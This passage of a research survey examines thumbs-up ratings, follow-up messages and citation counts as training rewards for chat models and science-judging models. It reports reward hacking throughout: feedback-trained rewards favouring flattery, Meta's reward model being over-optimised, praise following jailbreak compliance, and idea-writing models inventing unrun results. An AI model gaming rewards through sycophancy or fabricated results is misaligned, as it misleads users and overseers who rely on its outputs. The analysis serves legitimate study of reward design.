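Meta ran into similar problems with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe training 15 versions of the model behind them. They trained smaller models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, or would carry on the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these predictions broadly agreed with the main reward model, which had learned from comparisons by trained annotators. The team still judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

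- People often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer. A model rewarded for thumbs therefore learns to write long answers instead of asking.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes, so the reward favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the kind of request. A reward model can do well by recognising romantic role-play or image generation, without judging the reply at all.
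- A user's mood from earlier in the conversation affects the label, whatever the latest reply was like.

Nie and colleagues now use the predictions only as an extra score for choosing which of several candidate replies to train on. Their main reward model was also vulnerable to over-optimisation. Version 12 beat its comparison model about 71% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, while real users' engagement fell. Engagement was Meta's goal, so the reward failed even as a predictor of popularity. The team has since aimed to keep that win rate below 65%.

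### What people type next

*Feedback by Design* (2026) points out that thumbs ratings are sparse and carry little information. Many researchers have therefore turned to users' next messages, which often contain a complaint, a correction or a clearer version of the request.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% were new requests, 26.5% were retries with feedback, nearly 5% were retries without feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. Retries with feedback were about 21 times as common as praise, whereas on Reddit upvotes outnumber downvotes three to one.

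Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. By Jin's figures, about four in ten follow-up messages contain feedback or praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read a small sample of 34 WildChat conversations themselves and counted about nine in ten, but they included rephrased requests and calls for more information as negative feedback. When they tested GPT-4o-mini as an automatic detector, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, so large automatic tallies can be far off.

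Liu, Zhang and Choi also found that the requests that led to praise in WildChat were, on average, the clearest and most demanding. In LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models, they were the poorest. Many came from people trying to get past a model's safety rules, who praised it when it complied. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. A developer who rewards every reply that earned a thank-you would therefore reward some replies that broke the safety rules.

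### Does training on feedback help?

Liu, Zhang and Choi trained two small models in several ways and had GPT-4 grade the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. The rows below use WildChat data. For the last three rows, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies for the small models to imitate.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
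|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Reward praised replies, penalise criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using feedback as a plain vote (second row) did little for Vicuna, and it helped Mistral less than imitating a better model on random requests did. Using the content of the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but much worse scores on the hard requests. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

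Jin and colleagues got better results by turning each complaint into a preference pair. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rewrite the reply in response to the user's complaint, and labelled the rewrite as better than the original. After training, the model's replies beat ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5%, according to an AI judge given each user's history. A control model trained on rewrites made without the complaint reached 46.3%, so the complaints account for about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain.

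Filtering mattered even more. The gain was 23.4 points when a reward model discarded the poor rewrites, but only 2.5 when the team kept them all. Jin and colleagues conclude that human interaction data need quality control, but their result also means that much of the judging came from the reward model.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that studies like these underrate feedback because AI judges miss the improvements it produces. They planted errors in good answers, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers with and without simulated feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. When the larger model fixed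 an error only with feedback, a strong AI judge preferred the corrected revision to the uncorrected one just 54.6% of the time.

On real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The check also measured whether the revision addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read it. And the models in these experiments revised answers, whereas Liu, Zhang and Choi trained a model on feedback.

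Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 48% of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were more like the complaint of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such a complaint is useful for serving that user, but a developer who uses it as a general label teaches the model that vegan recipes are better.

Some systems fill gaps in the feedback with a model's judgement. In the labelling rules for *WildReward* (2026), a message such as "Okay, next question" is neutral by default, but the labeller may mark it as positive if the reply looks excellent, or as negative if it looks poor. This yields more labels, but some of them reflect only the model's judgement.

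### Pleasing answers and popular questions

Votes can go wrong in two ways that need different remedies. They can favour the more pleasing of two answers to the same question, as with GPT-4o, or they can favour whatever answers the most common question. Take two invented questions on a programming site:

| Question | Votes for the best answer | Votes for a weaker answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I reverse a list? | 4,000 | 300 |
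| Why does my program freeze only under heavy load? | 12 | 3 |

A developer who keeps only answers with at least 100 votes gets both answers about lists and none to the hard question about the freezing program. The weaker list answer has 25 times as many votes as the best answer to the hard question, because far more people need to reverse a list. GPT-2's karma threshold has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree because it is only three points.

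Comparing answers only within a question removes most of this error. The recipe of Askell and colleagues takes at most one pair from each question, so the 4,000 votes have no more influence than the 12. Some bias remains because a hard question with a single answer, or with two that nobody voted on, produces no pair. Another remedy is to cap each source's share of the data. Meta let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations it selected for training.

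Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove voters' preference for flattery, because a flattering reply and an honest one can both answer it. Taking fewer examples from popular topics doesn't remove the preference either, and collecting more votes would only measure it more precisely. Correcting for it requires evidence other than votes, such as a test of whether the code runs, an evaluation built to detect sycophancy, or a check on whether the person still thought the advice was good a month later.

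Chat feedback is harder to correct than votes on Stack Exchange because users usually see only one reply to a request. Without a second reply for comparison, a thumbs-up reflects both the quality of the reply and the kind of request. Developers can show two replies side by side and ask which is better, as OpenAI does in some of its trials, or create the missing reply afterwards, as Jin and colleagues did with their rewrites. Both methods allow replies to the same request to be compared, but either can still favor a pleasing reply over a better one.

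## Citation counts as a reward for scientific judgement

A citation looks like a more considered judgement than a thumbs-up. Anyone with an account can give a thumbs-up in a second, while a citation comes from a researcher writing a paper, often years after the cited work appeared. In 2026 several teams used citations to train models to judge research ideas, and some went on to train models to write them. A computer can't check the results of either task the way it can check whether a program runs.

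### Training a judge on 720,341 pairs

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They turn citation counts into preference pairs, train a judge on the pairs, and then use the judge to reward a second model that writes research ideas.

The judge's training pairs came from 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science. Each pair matched two papers from the same subcategory and a similar date whose citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 100 citations could be paired with one that had 70, but not with one that had 75. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics, so the judge learned mostly from what physicists cite.

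The judge, SciJudge, is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and names the one it predicts has more citations. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. For each pair, the training procedure samples eight answers and compares each score with the average of the eight. If six are right, the average is 0.75, so the procedure makes the six right answers slightly more likely and the two wrong ones much less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the pair doesn't change the judge.

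Language models tend to favour whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore tested each pair of papers in both orders and counted the judge as correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always names the first paper scores 0%. The smallest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards. Much of that gain must have come from learning to ignore the order.

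The table shows results for the largest Qwen3 judge, which has 30 billion parameters and is based on an open model from Alibaba.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
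| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, the strongest model Tong and colleagues compared with SciJudge, scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. The two models' scores differ by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), and SciJudge did better on physics (81.2% against 77.4%), the field it was mostly trained on.

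The result for 2025 is good evidence that the judge had not just memorised famous papers, because it still gained about 12 points on the 194 pairs of papers published after its base model was released. But Tong and colleagues collected these citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were 7 to 19 months old, so the test measures early attention rather than the long-term impact they set out to predict.

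What the judge learned carries over only partly between fields. A version trained only on computer science rose from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, while the judge trained on every field reached 81.2%.

A judge could also score well by recognising a famous laboratory or a fashionable topic. To check this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, came out in the same quarter and belonged to the same subcategories. They built another 245 pairs with closely matching topics. On both sets, training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so prestige and topic can't explain the whole gain. But these controls don't hold the type of paper constant, so one paper in a pair may present a software library and the other a finding.

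### Rewarding ideas by their win rate

The idea writer, SciThinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. No citation counts exist for an idea that nobody has published, so the judge takes their place. For each starting paper the model writes a group of ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other:

win rate of an idea = comparisons it wins / (number of ideas in the group − 1)

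Suppose a model writes four ideas in response to a paper on sorting chest X-rays by urgency. The judge makes six comparisons, and each idea takes part in three. The results below are invented.

| Idea | Wins against | Win rate | Distance from the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software toolkit for sorting X-rays | All three others | 3/3 = 1.00 | +1.34 |
| A way to adapt the software to new scanners | Test set, study of doctors | 2/3 = 0.67 | +0.45 |
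| A shared test set from 40 hospitals | Study of doctors | 1/3 = 0.33 | −0.45 |
| A study of whether doctors' urgency labels are wrong | None | 0/3 = 0.00 | −1.34 |

Training makes the first two ideas more likely and the last two less likely, in proportion to the values in the last column. In SciThinker's training, each group had eight ideas, which required 28 comparisons.

The average win rate is always 0.5 because every comparison has exactly one winner. Four poor ideas therefore earn the same rewards as four excellent ones, and the model learns only which of its own ideas the judge prefers. A narrow win also counts as much as an overwhelming one, so in the example, a judge that slightly favours toolkits would push the model as hard as a judge that had found a much better idea.

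Tong and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter judge for this stage, although it scored 77.3% on the main citation test and the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7%. They trained SciThinker on 4,000 starting papers and tested it on 200 others from the same months and 200 from later in 2025. The 30-billion-parameter SciThinker beat the same model without this training on 81.5% of the first set and 83.0% of the second. The 4-billion-parameter version beat its untrained counterpart on 76.5% and 76.0%.

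Most of that advantage did not depend on the citation labels. When Tong and colleagues replaced the trained judge with the same 4-billion-parameter model without the citation training, the larger idea writer still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time in the two sets. Citation training therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points above an even 50% in the first set and 12.5 of the 33 in the second.

### Who judged the ideas

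Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), not human researchers, judged each pair of ideas in these tests by majority vote. They were given the judge's prompt from training, which was to predict which of two papers would have the higher citation count. The win rates therefore show that training moved the ideas towards what language models expect to be cited. They don't show that the ideas are sound or new, and nobody carried any of them out, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

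Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of their pairs of real papers. But unlike the real abstracts, the generated ones don't report results that anyone obtained. In one published example, SciThinker generated an abstract that proposes a new way to train reasoning models and reports that tests on mathematics, code and science problems confirmed its advantages, although nobody had run those tests. An idea writer could raise its win rate by inventing better results, and neither the judge nor the panel could detect this from an abstract.

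The three models on the judging panel were also SciThinker's competitors in another test. SciThinker's average win rate against them was 54.2%, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro, winning 43.0% of those contests. If language models prefer writing like their own, the panel would have favored the competitors, so bias may have lowered SciThinker's win rate in this test.

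In the example about training reasoning models, the panel's explanations favoured the winning idea because it was "better-branded" (Gemini 3 Pro), easy for other researchers to adopt (GLM-5) and broadly reusable (GPT-5.2). These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they are also properties of a good tool, and a study showing that a field has misunderstood something might have none of them.

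### Raw counts and fixed thresholds

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, used citations to train a model that reviews papers. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate human reviews, then rewarded it for giving high ratings to papers that later collected many citations. The rating runs from 1 to 10, and the reward depends on how close it comes to a target:

target = citations / 5, but never more than 10

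reward = 10 − 1.8 × (distance between rating and target) + 4 if the paper has over 150 citations and the rating is at least 7

The reward can't fall below 1. The formula gives these results for a cautious rating and a generous one:

| Citations | Target | Reward for a rating of 4 | Reward for a rating of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.0 | 10.4 |

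A paper with 5,000 citations earns the same rewards as one with 200, which keeps a few very high counts from dominating the training. But the formula doesn't adjust for field or age. The papers came from 2018 to 2025, and Rasool and colleagues collected all the counts in December 2025. An excellent theory paper from spring 2025 might have had 15 citations, and the reward would have trained the model to rate it 3 out of 10.

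Rasool and colleagues tested the model on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. The rank correlation between its ratings and the papers' citations was 0.61 overall and 0.78 among the 1,000 most cited. For the original human reviewers, they report a correlation of 0.49 on those 1,000. That correlation is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' average ratings, which were 5.32 for the most cited tenth and 5.06 for the least cited tenth.

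To test whether the raw counts had misled the model, they replaced each paper's count with its percentile among papers from the same year and research area. The correlation among the top 1,000 fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. Retraining the model with a normalised reward raised its correlation with the percentiles across all 2,365 papers only from 0.623 to 0.641. Field and age seem to matter less here than you might expect from a reward based on raw counts.

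The normalisation is coarse, though, with five areas such as theory, vision and language, and it does not correct for differences between types of paper within an area. Rasool and colleagues note that applied papers and benchmarks tend to collect more citations than theoretical work of comparable quality. Their model rated some rejected papers highly, including MMBench, a benchmark with 1,618 citations, which it scored at 7.70 against the reviewers' 5.25.

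Training on citations did not make the reviews themselves better. In a small blinded comparison on 40 papers, reviews from the citation-trained version scored 3.84 for factual accuracy, while reviews from the version trained only on human reviews scored 3.92. Rasool and colleagues present the rating as an optional flag for editors and advise against using it to accept or reject papers. They warn that authors would rewrite titles and abstracts to get higher ratings, and that a low prediction could make a paper less visible and so cause the low citation count it predicted.

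### Bands instead of pairs

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise the pairs that Tong and colleagues use. A pair records only which paper has more citations, so it discards the difference between a paper with 30 citations and one with 3,000. The two papers also usually have different aims, so a judge can rely on how popular a topic is or how an abstract describes its results.

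Kale and colleagues sorted papers into five bands by average citations per year since publication, from almost none to at least 40. They used a language model to extract each paper's research goal and main idea, but not its results. They also removed about 32,000 surveys and reviews, so their reward can't favour them. The bands correct for age but not for field, although the data cover work that combines computer science with other disciplines.

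The reward model reads a goal and an idea and predicts the band. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing and 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training, and it was at most one band off 90.6% of the time. Part of this success may come from the goal alone, because a popular goal would predict a high band whatever the idea. Each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so the model never saw two ideas for the same goal during training.

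Kale and colleagues used this model to train an idea writer, with the predicted band as the reward, from 0 for the lowest to 5 for the highest. All the ideas in a group answered the same goal, so a popular goal couldn't give one an advantage over another. If every idea in a group gets the same band, the idea writer learns nothing from that group. SciThinker's tournament, by contrast, always ranks the ideas, even when they are equally good and the ranking is mostly noise.

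Language models also judged these ideas, but they were shown the idea from the original paper and asked whether the new one was impactful by comparison. By majority vote, 51.7% of the trained model's ideas passed, compared with 30.7% before any training. The three judges' pass rates varied widely: GPT-4.1 passed 81.8% of the trained model's ideas and GPT-5.1 passed 19.9%. All three ranked the trained model first, so the improvement is more reliable than any of the percentages.

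The trained model still produced made-up results, even though results had been removed from the training text. In the example that Kale and colleagues discuss at length, the model's idea for detecting fake faces includes a claim of record performance on two benchmarks. They attribute the idea's success to its being more concrete than competing ideas.

### Predicting PageRank, patents and prizes

A paper's PageRank, computed on citations instead of links, is another possible target. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a small network to predict both citations and PageRank. They measured both at fixed intervals of one to five years after publication, which makes papers of different ages comparable. For papers from 2021, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome after five years was 0.62 for citations and 0.47 for PageRank. They suggest that PageRank is harder to predict because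 it depends on what later happens to the papers that cite the work, which is hard to infer from an abstract.

They then used the PageRank predictions to choose among research ideas. This experiment comes closer than the others to showing what such a predictor selects for. A language model combined an older, central paper with a recent one to write 32 candidate ideas, and the predictor picked the best. GPT-5.4 compared the winners with single, unselected ideas, scoring each from 1 to 10 on four criteria. Over 300 trials, the selected ideas scored 0.82 points higher on significance and 0.24 higher on clarity, but the differences in novelty and technical soundness were close to zero (0.01 and −0.06).

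That fits the worry that citation-based rewards favour useful work over new or careful work. But it is only one judge's view, and the predictor had helped to choose the recent papers, so the gain may come partly from better starting material. Picking the ideas with a language model instead raised all four scores, and GPT-5.4 chose those ideas 62% of the time and the predictor's 22%. Language models may favour similar ideas, so this comparison doesn't show which ideas researchers would prefer.

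In *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 215,928 pairs across 19 fields with seven labels: citations, awards, patent references, media attention, GitHub stars, dataset downloads and model downloads. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on all seven had the best average accuracy of the models they tested, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini. Six of the labels are still usage counts, and a reusable tool is likely to do well on most of them. The exception is awards, which a committee decides after considering the work itself.

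Zhu and colleagues paired each Nobel-winning paper with another by the same scientist, which rules out the author's fame as an explanation. In computer science, they paired papers that won best-paper awards with others from the same conference.

| Team | What the model learns to predict | Corrected for age | Corrected for field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | Yes | Yes |
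| Rasool and colleagues | A rating based on citations, with a bonus above 150 | Only in a later check | Only in a later check |
| Kale and colleagues | One of five bands of citations per year | Yes | No |
| Li and Jacobson | Citations and PageRank after one to five years | Yes | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Which of two items leads on one of seven measures | Yes, for citations | Yes |

### What the label leaves out

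The citation labels don't record why anyone cited a paper. The survey of citing authors suggests that the labels are right more often than not, but a software library, a review article and a discovery all get the same label if they have the same number of citations.

Given Open3D, a library for handling 3D data, and a new method for improving 3D scans, SciJudge chose the library on the grounds that people cite software whenever they use it. It was right, and Tong and colleagues conclude from the example that shared infrastructure can predict citations better than novelty does. In another pair, SciJudge chose a report on the Kimi k1.5 language model over a paper with formal proofs, on the grounds that the proofs paper was rigorous but specialised.

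In one of its errors, the judge preferred OpenCIL, a benchmark that came with a new method, to an overview of the design of YOLOv11, a popular program for finding objects in images. It did so partly because the overview only reviewed an update to an existing model. The overview had more citations, probably because people who use YOLOv11 want something to cite, as people who measured protein cited Lowry. This was a test pair, but during training the same answer would have earned 0, and the judge would have become less likely to reason that a new method deserves more credit than a description.

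### Do the review scores answer the objection?

Tong and colleagues argue that the judge has learned something broader than citation habits, because training on citations raised its accuracy on peer review almost as much as on citations. Reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, score a paper before its published version has any citations, and they are supposed to care about novelty and rigour.

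This is real evidence, but the test was easy. Tong and colleagues dropped submissions on which the reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only those in the top and bottom 10% of ratings for each year. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One published example pairs a theoretical paper rated 10 on average with a rejected one rated 0. Even a judge that favours tools would pass such a test if it could recognise a very weak paper.

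Citation counts match reviewers' judgements much less closely when papers are of similar quality. Among accepted papers, Rasool and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.18 between reviewers' ratings and later citations. The correlation is low partly because accepted papers have similar ratings, but a developer would want help comparing such papers, and the test excludes those comparisons.

The judge may also have been answering a different question when it was tested on review scores. In the example with the theoretical paper, it reasons about which paper ICLR is more likely to accept, and argues that the conference values theory. A model can learn from citation pairs to compare two abstracts carefully and consistently, and apply that skill to whatever the prompt asks. Its improvement on review scores would then be weak evidence of what it prefers when the prompt asks about citations,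 which is the question it answered when rewarding ideas.

The other transfer result is an even weaker defence, because the online attention score is another usage count. It adds up mentions in news, social media, patents and blogs. Tong and colleagues themselves point out that it doesn't measure quality.

### A test for routine work

A direct test would use pairs of papers with nearly equal citation counts, where one is a tool or overview and the other reports a finding. Because the counts barely differ, an unbiased predictor of citations should choose the tool or overview about half the time. If SciJudge chose it 70% of the time, it would be exaggerating the citation advantage such papers already have.

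A judge could pass that test and still favour routine work, because it would have learned that work's real advantage in citations. Measuring this requires pairs in which an independent judgement favours the less cited paper. The 541 pairs that Tong and colleagues linked to a single professor are a good source of candidates. They could ask each professor which of the two papers mattered more, much as Ioannidis and colleagues asked biomedical scientists to rate their own work, and keep the pairs where the professor chooses the less cited paper. The Nobel and best-paper pairs could serve the same purpose, but only for awards announced after a model's training data ends, since the model may already know who won the earlier ones.

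Comparing the judge before and after its citation training would help test the objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained model agreed with the professors on 45% of these pairs and the trained one on 25%. The training would then have taught it to prefer widely used papers to important ones, and sorting the pairs by type of paper would show whether the preferred ones were mostly tools and overviews. If agreement stayed at 45%, the objection would be much weaker.

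The idea writer is easier to check, because the check needs no new judgements of quality. Tong and colleagues could have someone sort the ideas it wrote before and after training into toolkits, benchmarks, new methods and attempts to test an accepted result, without telling that person which model wrote which idea. If training led to fewer attempts to test accepted results and more toolkits and benchmarks, the reward would be steering the model towards work that other people can reuse, regardless of its win rates.

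## Weighting each use by its function

A plain citation count adds one for every citation, whether the citing paper borrowed a method or only needed something for its opening sentence. Function-aware weighting gives each use a weight that depends on its function before adding the uses up:

weighted count = sum, over all functions, of (weight of the function × number of uses with that function)

If every weight is 1, this is the plain count. Take two invented papers, one presenting a software toolkit and the other a finding:

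| | Background | Use | Extension | All citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | 600 | 390 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Finding | 150 | 30 | 120 | 300 |

Either paper can come out ahead, depending on the weights:

| Weight for background, use, extension | Toolkit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 400 | 150 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 1 | 148 | 141 |
| 0, 0.2, 1 | 88 | 126 |

The toolkit still ranks above the finding when background citations are left out. The finding moves ahead only if a use also counts for much less than an extension, and even then, giving background citations a weight of 0.1 puts the toolkit back in front.

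### Correcting for exposure alone

Field normalisation corrects for exposure but treats all citations alike. *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)* (Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) divides a paper's citations per year by the rate expected for its field. The field consists of the papers that other papers cite alongside it, and the expected rate is based on the average citation rate of those papers' journals. The result is calibrated against a comparison group, such as papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, so that a ratio of 1 is typical for that group. A paper that collects 15 citations a year where a comparable one would collect 5 has a ratio of 3.

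This definition of a field is based on which papers researchers cite together. For example, one paper about peptides that resemble a little-known family of toxins is cited alongside papers in evolutionary biology, genetics and pharmacology, which no single journal category would cover. Hutchins and colleagues report that the ratio agrees strongly with experts' opinions of biomedical papers.

That is a good reason to correct for field and age, but the correction still counts every citation equally. If the toolkit and the finding have the same expected rate, dividing both counts by it leaves the toolkit 3.3 times ahead. Propensity weighting has the same limit for clicks. A developer can correct for both function and field by weighting each citation by its function, then dividing the paper's weighted count by the weighted count expected in its field.

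### Weights based on mentions and sections

Authors tend to mention a work more than once when they depend on it. Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Measuring academic influence*, using 100 papers whose authors had marked their essential references, about three of 31 per paper. They then used F1 scores to find which measurable features best identified those references.

Picking references at random scored 0.10, picking those most cited in the wider literature scored 0.12, and picking those the paper mentioned most often scored 0.35. The best model reached 0.42 by also using how closely the reference's title matched the main sections of the paper, how many sections mentioned the reference, and whether it was a self-citation. Using every available feature lowered the score to 0.37.

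Zhu and colleagues turned mentions into a weighted count:

weighted count = sum, over all citing papers, of (number of mentions)²

When the number of times a paper mentions a work is squared, one paper that mentions it four times adds as much as 16 papers that mention it once. The square is meant to favour repeated mentions, though other functions might work too. Squaring also magnifies counting errors. If the software misses one of two mentions, the weight falls from 4 to 1. Pride and Knoth checked extraction tools on ten papers and found that the tools often miscounted.

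The team tried the formula on 18,290 papers in computational linguistics. Among the 100 most cited papers, the weighted and plain rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but in each of the next nine groups of 100 it was between −0.13 and 0.30. A drop is expected because papers within a lower group have nearly equal plain counts, so almost any reweighting would reorder them.

They also ranked researchers by the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each, and by a version that used the weighted counts. They then checked where the 17 Fellows of the field's main association appeared in each ranking. The weighted version placed some Fellows higher (an average precision of 14% against 10%), but both rankings had five Fellows in their top 17. The gain is small, and the test covers only one honour in one field.

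Other proposals give less weight to citations in introductions and literature reviews and more to those in methods sections. Thelwall (2019), in *Should Citations be Counted Separately from Each Originating Section?*, examined 19 million citations from 799,055 articles in 22 fields to see whether section headings are reliable enough for this. If a paper mentions an article twice in its introduction and once in its discussion, the article gets two-thirds of an introduction citation and one-third of a discussion citation.

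Thelwall concludes that section headings are only partly reliable across science as a whole. Some highly cited articles seemed to be cited mainly in introductions only because the citing papers had no separate literature review. Rankings by citations from a single section also differed greatly from rankings by total citations, with correlations from 0.09 for conclusions to 0.44 for discussions. Thelwall warns against reading much into these correlations because most of the articles had few citations.

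Methods sections were more informative, and the two articles with the largest share of citations from those sections were methods papers. An earlier analysis that Thelwall cites found that researchers cited 90 of the 100 most cited papers in the same collection for their methods. In a field whose papers share a standard layout, section counts could therefore help a developer identify tools before deciding how much weight to give them.

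Counting mentions and weighting by section could also work for links between websites, as Zhu and colleagues suggest for mentions. A link inside an article would then count for more than a button in a page's footer. A GitHub star has no surrounding text, so neither method applies to it.

### Labels for influence and support

Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, labels a citation "highly influential" when the cited work had a significant impact on the citing paper, according to its page *Our Product*. The talk *Semantic Scholar* explains that the classifier that assigns this label uses where the paper cites the work, how often, and in what words. Counting only highly influential citations gives them a weight of 1 and all others 0.

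The method goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), which labelled the 465 pairs of papers that Pride and Knoth later reused. It graded each citation 0 for related work, 1 for comparison, 2 for use or 3 for extension, and counted only use and extension as important. The best single feature for identifying important citations was the number of mentions in each section, ahead of the total number of mentions. PageRank and the number of later papers that cite the work directly or through others were among the least useful.

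Treating citations made for comparison as unimportant suits a search engine that helps people find work built on a paper. But the same rule would discard the invented X-ray paper's citation to Dube, no matter how much the result depended on the comparison.

Another service, scite, labels citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. According to a researcher who has analysed its data, quoted in the review *Scite*, most citations are labelled as mentions because the classifier is trained to be cautious. The review adds that a high count of mentions may therefore be little more informative than a total citation count. The service also counts each citing statement in a paper's text, so one paper can add several to the total.

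A paper can depend entirely on a method without providing any evidence for it, and scite would label that citation a mention. A supporting label also doesn't show that the citing paper described the work correctly. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) cites an analysis of prestigious science journals that found errors of meaning in 25% of citations on average. It also points out that existing tools examine the citing text without checking whether the source contains the claim attributed to it.

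### The contribution tree

These methods all give a citation a weight without asking how much of the citing paper it accounts for. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, start from that question. The ideal answer would compare a paper with versions of it written without some of its references, and give each reference the average difference it makes. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. Nobody can observe those alternative versions, so the team divides up the text of the one version that exists:

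1. The whole paper starts with a score of 1.
2. A language model divides that score among the sections according to how much each contributes, then divides each section's score among its paragraphs. The team asks five times and averages the answers.
3. The model splits each paragraph's score between the authors' own ideas and the work they cite.
4. It divides the cited part among the passages that discuss references. References in the same passage share its score equally.

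In the invented X-ray paper, for example, the introduction might score 0.2, the method section 0.5 and the results 0.3. The method section's two paragraphs might then get 40% and 60% of its score.

| Paragraph | Score | Share from cited work | Kept by the paper | Passed to references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.20 | 60% | 0.08 | Adeyemi 0.04, Brandt 0.08 |
| Method: the existing tool | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 | Castellano 0.10 |
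| Method: the new training procedure | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 | None |
| Results | 0.30 | 20% | 0.24 | Castellano 0.03, Dube 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Castellano gets 0.13, Brandt 0.08, Adeyemi 0.04 and Dube 0.03. A citation index would count each of them once. Dube gets the least even if matching Dube's accuracy is the paper's main achievement, because most of a results paragraph counts as the authors' own work, and Dube and Castellano split the rest equally.

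In a collection of papers, credit can pass along chains of citations. Each paper starts with one unit of credit, keeps its own share and passes the rest to the papers it cites, which do the same with what they receive. If Castellano's paper keeps 80% of its credit, it keeps about 0.10 of the 0.13 units it receives. A paper's influence score is the credit it has kept from other papers, divided by the total that all papers have kept from other papers.

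Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on 17 papers that cite one another. The transformer paper had the most citations within the group, six, but an influence score of 0.122. A 2014 machine-translation paper by Bahdanau and colleagues had three citations and a score of 0.475. The result makes historical sense. The machine-translation paper introduced the attention mechanism that the transformer builds on, so part of the transformer paper's credit passes to the earlier paper.

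The choice of papers also matters, because eight of the other 16 are in the transformer paper's reference list, which makes the group well suited to showing credit flowing out of it. The papers kept less than 1.8 of the 17 units from one another. The machine-translation paper accounts for 47.5% of that credit, and it kept only 0.834 units in total, including its own starting share.

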